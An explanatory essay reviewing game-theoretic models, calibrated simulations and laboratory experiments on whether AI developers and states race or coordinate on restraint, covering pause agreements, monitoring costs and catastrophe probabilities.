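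When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If a single firm could convincingly promise to go slowly, its competitors would slow down as well.

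The critical number also affects whether governments should limit access to resources such as computer chips. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes the technology more or less dangerous on arrival depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make the technology safer because firms spend some of them on precautions. In a race between two or three developers, a limit on chips could therefore make the technology more dangerous.

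A government can merge or regulate firms that compete in one market, but nobody can merge the United States and China. Allies could still reduce the number of separate projects by sharing one.

### When rivals choose to stop

When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines how far two rivals would go before they stopped. The rivals are profit-seeking firms, and the paper suggests only in a footnote that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

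Both firms advance at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster that permanently ends all profits can occur at some hazard rate. This rate depends only on the frontier, the level the more advanced firm has reached, and never falls as the frontier advances. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built and the disaster can no longer occur, so the danger is a step risk, like that of the first atomic test.

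A firm deciding whether to continue alone compares the proportional rate at which further progress would raise its profits with the hazard rate. Early in the race the hazard is low, so each firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, each would be willing to stop if the other did.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, the final frontier lies between two points. The lower point is where a monopolist would stop, that is, a firm whose rival never moved past the start. Under the model's assumptions, a rival's progress can only strengthen a firm's reason to continue, so competing firms go at least this far.

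The upper point is where a firm would stop if it always believed, mistakenly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm keeps expecting a little more work to put it ahead, but the rival keeps pace. Eventually the hazard grows so high that even the lead it expects wouldn't justify the risk. Firms that see each other's actions clearly never go past this point. Each knows that stopping there would end the race, because the other would notice, have nothing to gain by continuing alone, and stop too.

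The two firms will not stop together before the upper point, because a firm that saw its rival stop would want to carry on and take the lead. Either both continue to the upper point, or one stops early and lets the other lead.

One example in the paper shows how much an agreement could matter. Two firms share a market, and the more advanced firm has the larger share. The value of what each firm competes for grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as its technology improves, and a firm level with its rival expects to gain another 0.5 a year by taking customers from it. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. The lower point then comes after 1.9 years and the upper point after 3.5, and in the equilibrium calculated in the paper both firms go to the upper point. By then the chance that disaster has struck is 78%.

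If the firms could instead make a binding agreement to stop together, they would ignore the 0.5, since neither gains customers when both advance. They would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster. The parameters are arbitrary, so we can learn little about any real technology from the size of the gap. But the gap has a more general cause, which is that each firm counts the customers it hopes to win but not the ones its rival would lose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates the size of several such pressures with a calibrated model.

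The result holds only if the danger ends when the race ends. If the technology poses a state risk, as nuclear arsenals do, the danger continues after the race, and stopping removes only the extra risk that further progress would add. A high risk that doesn't rise with progress therefore does nothing to discourage a race. It can even prolong one, because firms that already expect to be ruined have little left to lose.

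The result also changes if firms can restart after stopping. The threat of a renewed race might lead both firms to stop early, but similar threats could sustain a race beyond the upper point. This matters for states because they can usually restart a weapons programme.

### Slow news and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the rival keeps racing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger of disaster remains. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both stop, and the model doesn't predict which equilibrium the firms would reach.

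In the paper's numerical example, the hazard rate is 1 per unit of time, so disaster comes after one unit on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. With an average delay of exactly 15 units, the news has a one in sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster. That chance is enough to make stopping first as good as racing, because racing forever makes disaster certain. Firms that doubted the danger would need much faster news to make stopping first as good as racing.

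When detection is fast, every race ends, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first, so both go somewhat beyond the upper point while they wait. The paper shows that this overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay, so it disappears as detection becomes immediate.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. A government whose leader was certain that the danger was imaginary would behave in much the same way. Trust in this model is the probability that the rival is rational, a narrower idea than the expectation that it will keep its word. If the average delay is two units, the paper's formulas give three zones:

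- Below about 9% trust, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop immediately or may all race for ever, and both are equilibria.
- Above about 17%, a firm may be willing to stop first. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, two rational firms have at most a 4.4% chance of racing for ever.

These thresholds are low because disaster is so likely in the example, and a milder hazard would change them. But the example always requires some trust. Even if each firm could see immediately when the other stopped, both would race to disaster if each thought the other was less than about 5% likely to be rational.

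When trust is limited, faster detection can also make it harder for rival firms to stop. If one firm stops first and hopes the other will follow, faster detection helps because the other learns sooner that it has stopped. But if both have agreed to stop at the same moment on a set date, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation by shortening the wait, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

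Suppose trust is 8.3%. If confirmation takes three units of time on average, waiting for it is so dangerous that rational firms can keep to the agreed date. If it takes one unit, each firm would prefer to wait, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes half a unit, going first becomes worthwhile and the race can end again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that a larger improvement would have supported.

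### What rivals should be able to see

More information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while faster information usually makes it safer in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. The two models differ in what competitors learn about each other. In the first, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and a team that learns the race is close has more reason to cut corners. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so none can respond if a rival slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn that a rival has stopped, which removes much of the reason to continue. The firms advance at the same speed, so they have no hidden gap in capability to discover.

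Governments might therefore want to make a halt easy to see, without necessarily showing how advanced their programmes are. This is difficult because inspectors who confirm that a bomb factory has closed will probably also learn roughly how many bombs it could have made. Hiding capabilities isn't always safer, since Emery and colleagues found that public knowledge often helps when luck plays a large part.

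Military secrets are a further obstacle. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the state being inspected. The paper suggests that states could keep the data centres that train the most advanced AI systems apart from those their armed forces use, so that inspectors could visit the training centres without seeing the military ones.

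### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Neither side can therefore rely much on the other's promise to hold back unless somebody can enforce it. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares if they doubt that the others will stay. An agreement can hold in a trust dilemma without punishment if each side is confident enough that the other will keep to it.

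Many supporters of an American race to AGI see a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which opposes them, summarizes their view as the belief that if we don't build it, they will. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also opposes them but sets out their case in more detail. Supporters argue that AGI may be possible soon, and that whoever controls it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other state. They fear that an authoritarian state with that advantage might end free elections everywhere and make its rule permanent. They also believe that rivals are already racing or probably will.

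There are other arguments against slowing down. AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them, in which case slowing down would slow safety research too. AI that speeds up AI research could also turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Some opponents of a slowdown point to what competitors are doing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute opposed a halt by noting that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment.

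A state can accept that the technology might kill everyone and still choose to race. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example, although it opposes racing. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they expect China's building it to end in either loss of control or Chinese domination, and consider these equally bad, they will choose to build it.

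The paper argues that, even on the supporters' own assumptions, a state that took the risks seriously would prefer that nobody raced. If the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other state, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. Losing control of such a powerful system would be as dangerous as losing a war. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own government, which would defeat the aim of defending democracy.

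Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument in stages, using invented payoffs whose order matters more than their size. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. They then lower racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination when rivals can steal the technology or sabotage the project. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation can bring other benefits and make war less likely. Together, these changes turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

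With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. With the example payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, where mutual restraint is worth 10, the threshold falls to one in nine, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. But if being left behind is worth −10 in the first of these games, because it means permanent subjection, the required confidence rises to 85%. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a cautious government might well race. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to come second, which can't be determined by classifying the game as a trust dilemma.

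Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing may persuade others that they must race too. In mid-2025 they did not think a full race had begun, because governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries.

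Roussel and colleagues show how the same two states could face either game, depending on a few numbers. Each state chooses between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing, with no risk. C is the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of winning safely, and W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A parameter σ measures uncertainty about whether and how the technology can be built. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state will pause too when

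C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

where s = 0.85 is the safety level of a state that races, B = (1 − s)/σ, and e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the rival races, the state will pause only when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, a situation called preemption. If the harm is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they face a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does, which is called safe harmony.

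A fourth world, subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose C = 3 and the leader would win 88% of even contests. The leader then prefers to pause even if its rival races. The weaker state sees racing as its only chance to win, so it races even if the leader pauses. Better communication would not solve this, because the weaker state already knows that the leader has stopped and takes advantage of it.

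A smaller winner's advantage, W, makes pausing easier. With W = 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Promises to share the technology's benefits, if rivals believed them, could therefore complement warnings about its dangers.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause may be closer than people assume because concern about AI is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This evidence shows that people are worried, but it doesn't establish whether governments consider a catastrophe 1.6 times as important as victory. The formulas also make a pause look more attractive than a real ban would be, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still wins the technology safely. A real ban would deny it to both, so a state that expected to win would have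 less reason to accept one.

Greater danger does not always make restraint more attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which states deploy a technology early even though they expect it to do more harm than good. This range widens as the risk of catastrophe grows. The logic resembles Dziuda's explanation of why firms keep racing. If a rival will deploy the technology anyway, a state that holds back gives up the prize and still suffers the catastrophe. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a higher hazard makes firms stop sooner, because each can expect a rational rival to stop once it sees the race is over.

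The kind of game may also change as a technology develops. Early on, when the danger is small compared with the gains, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model advance whatever their rivals do, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. Once the danger has grown, each firm would stop if the other did. Governments that fail to agree on a halt today might agree on one later, but they would need a way to detect a halt quickly, which could take years to build.

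## Models that put numbers on racing and restraint

Game theory can show whether coordination raises or lowers a risk, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the effect, modellers calibrate a model by choosing parameters that reproduce target numbers, then change one feature at a time. The economist Li Gan did this for AI in two papers of November 2026, probably the most explicit attempt so far to measure the value of coordination. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing laboratories in one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country that is slightly behind. Both papers work through an illustrative scenario rather than make a forecast.

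### How delay can make a technology safer

Both papers cover a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do all the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. An index F measures capability, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. Each laboratory divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among customers, capability research and safety research, in shares of 45%, 50% and 5% at full speed. At that speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Gan took this length from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026.

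Total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does. If x is the share that goes to capability research, capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) is the productivity of research done with the help of AI at level F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff. Because of the square root, a laboratory needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast. Cutting research therefore causes less delay than one might expect. A laboratory that halves its research share finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, since it also has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

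The hazard rate, λ, depends on capability, on the speed of progress and on S, the stock of safety knowledge:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The h term is the state risk, which comes from having a system of a given capability, and the k term is the step risk, which comes from each gain in capability. At full speed the two contribute equally. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at any later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. A pause eliminates the step risk, and the state risk shrinks as researchers learn more. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, waiting never made a given level of technology safer.

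The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of λ over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Three quarters of this hazard falls in roughly the last three months, when capability rises fastest. A slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches those levels of capability, but it also spends longer at each one, so slowing down would only increase H if safety research produced no new knowledge.

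### What makes the laboratories race

In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize worth half of the total value at stake. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy all of the value at stake. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with about 33% if all three are level.

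If one of them delays alone for another month, its expected earnings fall by 2.75%. Of that, 0.25% is because later income is worth slightly less, and 2.5% is because the lost month lowers its chance of winning. Delaying alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by delaying together. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

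Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three, none of them moves ahead or falls behind. Each extra month loses only the 0.25%, and everyone's risk falls at the same time. The table shows the minimum cut in hazard that would justify one more month, and its implications, with each pressure present or absent.

| | Cut in hazard needed | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
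|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest for the prize, but each counts the full hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts a third of the hazard it adds | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether we end the contest before or after making laboratories count the full hazard. Ending the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If the laboratories already counted the full hazard, the probability would be 33%, and ending the contest would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other, since a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for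 speed. Neither order is more correct, and Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65%.

The common rule in this table is close to a total halt. It works only because compute keeps doubling. After 69 months the laboratory's stock has grown nearly 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the laboratory's entire starting stock. Companies might not keep buying chips at that rate for almost six years while their products barely improved. A milder rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

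If only one of the three laboratories adopts the 0.06% share, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the probability falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that the same rule would bring if it bound all three. A voluntary promise by all three would be unstable. At the slow pace, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by much less than 8.3%, so each laboratory would gain by secretly speeding up.

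The number of competitors also matters, as it did in the simpler race models. The probability is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. In Gan's model, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every laboratory published each discovery immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each one's research would raise the danger of the technology they all shared. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign competitors, whom the model does not include.

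### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and assign a board committee to oversee the results. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

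The accord sets no limit on speed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines for auditors, internal teams, standards for internal controls and board reviews, but none that limits speed. In Gan's model, the accord therefore leaves the race as fast as before, because each laboratory still gains as much from being early.

Audits might still lead companies to put more compute into safety research. If they raised its share from 5% to 25% at every laboratory, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond to the added safety by putting 75% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

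This result follows largely from how Gan represents the accord. The signatories also promised to fix any problems the auditors find. If a company had to stop training for three months to fix one, the accord would slow it down after all, but the model doesn't allow for that. The model also doesn't measure how well monitoring would catch dangerous systems before they did harm.

### When a rival abroad keeps going

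A government can impose a common rule on its own laboratories but not on those of another country. In Gan's second model, the leading country has a rival six months behind. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, by stealing or copying its methods, for example. If F_B is the follower's capability, it advances at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

where δ is the part of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, about 10.6%. When the leader halts, the follower at first catches up quickly. As the gap narrows it has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. If both δ and the pace of its own research stay constant, it draws level after

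ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. When copying contributes about four times as much as own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. A leader six months ahead could therefore stop for about 12 months before losing its lead.

The 12-month figure is an assumption. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States was 4 to 8 months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan chose 6 and 12 months as targets and worked backwards to calculate that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If better security halved the speed of copying, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

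The presence of this rival changes which domestic policies are safe. The 0.06% research share that was best for three laboratories in a closed country would let the follower overtake after 13.6 months. If the leader wants to stay ahead while keeping its research share constant and safety research at 5%, its best research share is 2.5%, which leaves a 57% chance of a global catastrophe. If both countries race, the chance is 80%. Raising safety research to 25%, with 5% for capability research, lowers the chance to 41%.

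Some domestic rules leave the world at greater risk than no rule would. A ceiling on monthly risk makes the leader slow down whenever its systems become too dangerous. This lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%. A rule that laboratories may do AI research only with older models has a similar effect, lowering the leader's own risk to 68% and raising the global risk to 87%. Both rules take effect mainly in the late stages, when AI is already very capable. The follower then catches up and spends months at the same dangerous level, and its safety research is only half as effective.

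The AI Futures Project considered a risk ceiling the ideal form of domestic regulation because it would slow the late stages, when extra time is most valuable. Gan's result does not refute this for a country with no close rival. Among the drawbacks, the project lists that more time at lower levels of capability might be better where rivals can easily steal or copy models.

Gan's reversal also depends on assuming that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the follower's. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it too is finished, the global risk is 99% when both countries race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the rule on older models. The domestic rules then do little to reduce the risk, but they no longer increase it.

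### Why a pause could expire

If both countries stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2.3%, still assuming that the danger ends with the first arrival. If the leader pauses alone for as long as it can, the probability is 29%. Each country would still like to advance secretly while the other waits, so Gan asks how much monitoring would prevent this and whether both would pay for it.

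Each government in the example values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2, an open race at 1.0 and waiting while its rival advances at 0.6. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If they discover it before the cheat has gained a decisive advantage, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with the 1.0 of an open race. If the cheat needs w months, it escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

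3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter a breakout. This is a modest standard, since a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Restraint raises it by 1.5 compared with racing, so a country will accept monitoring only if m is at most 0.056. Together, the two limits require w to be at least 6.9 months. At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, well above that minimum. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, and a secret programme launched later could use all of it. After a year of full compliance the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, the loss from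 monitoring strict enough to deter cheating exceeds either country's gain from the agreement, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

The table shows how this date moves when one assumption changes.

| | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
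| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in an open race, not half | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

At month 31.8, only 4.2 months of the 36-month pause remain, which is less than the follower would need to catch up. The scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, so the calculation no longer applies and month 31.8 is not a point at which cooperation breaks down.

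Matching safety research helps by lowering the risk under mutual restraint, from 10% to 6.8% in the example. This makes restraint worth more, so both governments are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspections. Agreement is harder between rivals that are nearly equal. A follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, even from six months behind. At the standard cost of monitoring, that never leaves enough time to respond. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin.

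Since the window shrinks as compute grows, negotiators could try to limit compute as well as research. If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly limited Iran's centrifuges and stock of enriched uranium, so that the country would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" because it could produce a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. The pause in its *AI 2040* scenario lasts five years, far beyond any of the dates in the table.

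It is somewhat unclear what a country would gain from a breakout. Gan assumes that a country that stops loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the level it had reached. Yet in the same model, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the takeoff first, at month 39.6. If finishing first is what counts, the follower has much less reason to cheat. The assumption makes more sense if a country could exploit a temporary lead, for instance by disabling the other's data centres.

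### Testing the numbers

The 75% probability at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also supposed that a ceiling on risk could reduce the figure to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with compute frozen, and calculated how productive safety research must be to achieve this. The benefit of every delay in both papers depends on that step.

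The common rule still lowers the risk under other assumptions about how productive safety research is, but the size of the reduction varies a good deal. If safety research is a quarter less productive, so that the 12-month pause would leave a 60% risk, racing laboratories have an 89% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a common rule lowers it to 7.4%. If safety research is twice as productive, the figures are 44% and 3.5%.

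The speed of the race is another input. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, then sets the reward for being early at whatever level makes this their best choice. The 18-month figure is therefore not evidence that competition makes laboratories go that fast. The procedure also assumes that the laboratories believe the 75% figure and respond rationally. Executives who thought the danger was slight might put just as much compute into capability research for a very small prize, and the model would wrongly treat competition as the cause of their speed.

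Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Rivalry for the prize accounts for 69% of that reduction if we remove it first and 20% if we remove it second, or 44% on average. Rivalry is no longer the larger of the two pressures, so the claim that it causes most of the danger holds only for people who think the danger is very high.

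The model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%, because laboratories would then put more than half their compute into research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous than the average future, but many researchers may still think the risk is too low for these results to apply.

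The model also fails when the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Each month then carries so much danger that a laboratory can reduce its exposure by going faster. With rivals at 50%, it would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as possible. This is a serious limitation because the median takeoff forecasts Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. If we keep the reward for being early at its original level instead of refitting it, laboratories facing a 9-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research. The probability of catastrophe is then 77%, and a common rule would lower it to about 10%.

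A takeoff of 36 months changes the results less. The common rule stretches the takeoff to 84 months and lowers the probability from 75% to 4%. The pause agreement between two countries lasts until month 19.1 instead of 18.9. But a completed 36-month pause leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, mostly because the follower's safety research is weaker.

A calibration can show whether a conclusion holds under changes like these, and which inputs it is sensitive to. In Gan's cases, a common rule is always safer than racing, usually several times safer, and restraint by one laboratory achieves only a fraction as much as a rule for everyone. How long an agreement lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, and hardly at all on the length of the takeoff. But recalculation cannot determine whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 75% or 5%, because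 that number is an input to the model. Better measurements of how laboratories divide their compute, or how quickly followers copy leaders, would improve some of the other inputs.

The dates for the pause agreement are the least secure results because they rest on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, including a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if neither does. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% and 2.3% instead, the leader would at first not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, because a race would be too dangerous. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the threat to restart becomes believable, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. In the 25% case, the threat is believable from the start, but both sides gain so little from restraint that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the standard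 cost of monitoring. Even where an agreement can hold, racing is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs do not determine which one two governments would choose.

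## Experiments with human players

When a model allows both racing and restraint, experimenters can put people in a similar position, pay them according to the results and watch what they choose. They can also change one rule while keeping the others fixed, which nobody can do with states.

### Reaching a shared target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, devised a game that thirty groups of six students played. Each student received €40 and in each of ten rounds put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

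Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, and the other five narrowly missed it. Only one group succeeded at 50% and none at 10%. But the target was clearly worth reaching only at 90%. A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds, while if nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep €4 at 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The real failures of coordination are therefore the five groups that missed the target at 90%.

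Communication helps players cooperate, even when their promises are not binding. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version of the game by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three players give the maximum and the other three give nothing for the first three rounds. This left the second three richer, and they usually went on giving less. When players could announce non-binding pledges, many more groups reached the target, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups also did better when players could tell one another only how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored these messages,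 but cooperative players became less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

*Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* varied fragmentation directly by having nine players contribute towards €180, either as a single group or in three subgroups of three. The results supported political scientist Elinor Ostrom's view that many small centres of decision can make progress on a global problem without waiting for one worldwide agreement. The subgroups are only a partial model of distrustful states, though, because players in a laboratory session have no history of hostility and no secrets to protect.

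### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the original game, everyone knew that €120 would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg removed this certainty and found that cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much they had to contribute, although groups coped well with uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be. Their later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about the required contribution it takes to cause this collapse.

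The experiments used groups of ten players and a single round. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150. If everyone buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, the group just reaches it. A player who then skips one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat. If instead the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip has only about a 1% chance of preventing the loss. That chance is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also earns €0.05 from the chip but pays €1 for it. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Uncertainty about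 the threshold therefore turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, in which all ten players would be better off if everyone bought every available chip and guaranteed their safety, but each does better by leaving the purchase to the others.

The table compares this calculation with the results, as Hurlstone and colleagues report them. Ten groups played under each condition.

| What players knew about the threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
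|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation disappears roughly where a chip becomes worth less to its buyer than it costs. This happens when the range is about 16 chips wide, a little over a tenth of the threshold.

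Most dangerous technologies have thresholds that are far less certain than this. Nobody knows how many burning cities would darken the sky enough to cause a worldwide famine, or how capable an AI system must be before people can no longer control it. If governments knew the exact point, each would have a strong reason to stop just short of it as long as the others did too. When they don't know, each further step adds a small risk of disaster for everyone, while the state that takes it gets most of the benefit. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate would have to fall almost to zero to change countries' incentives, and that science can never reduce it that far.

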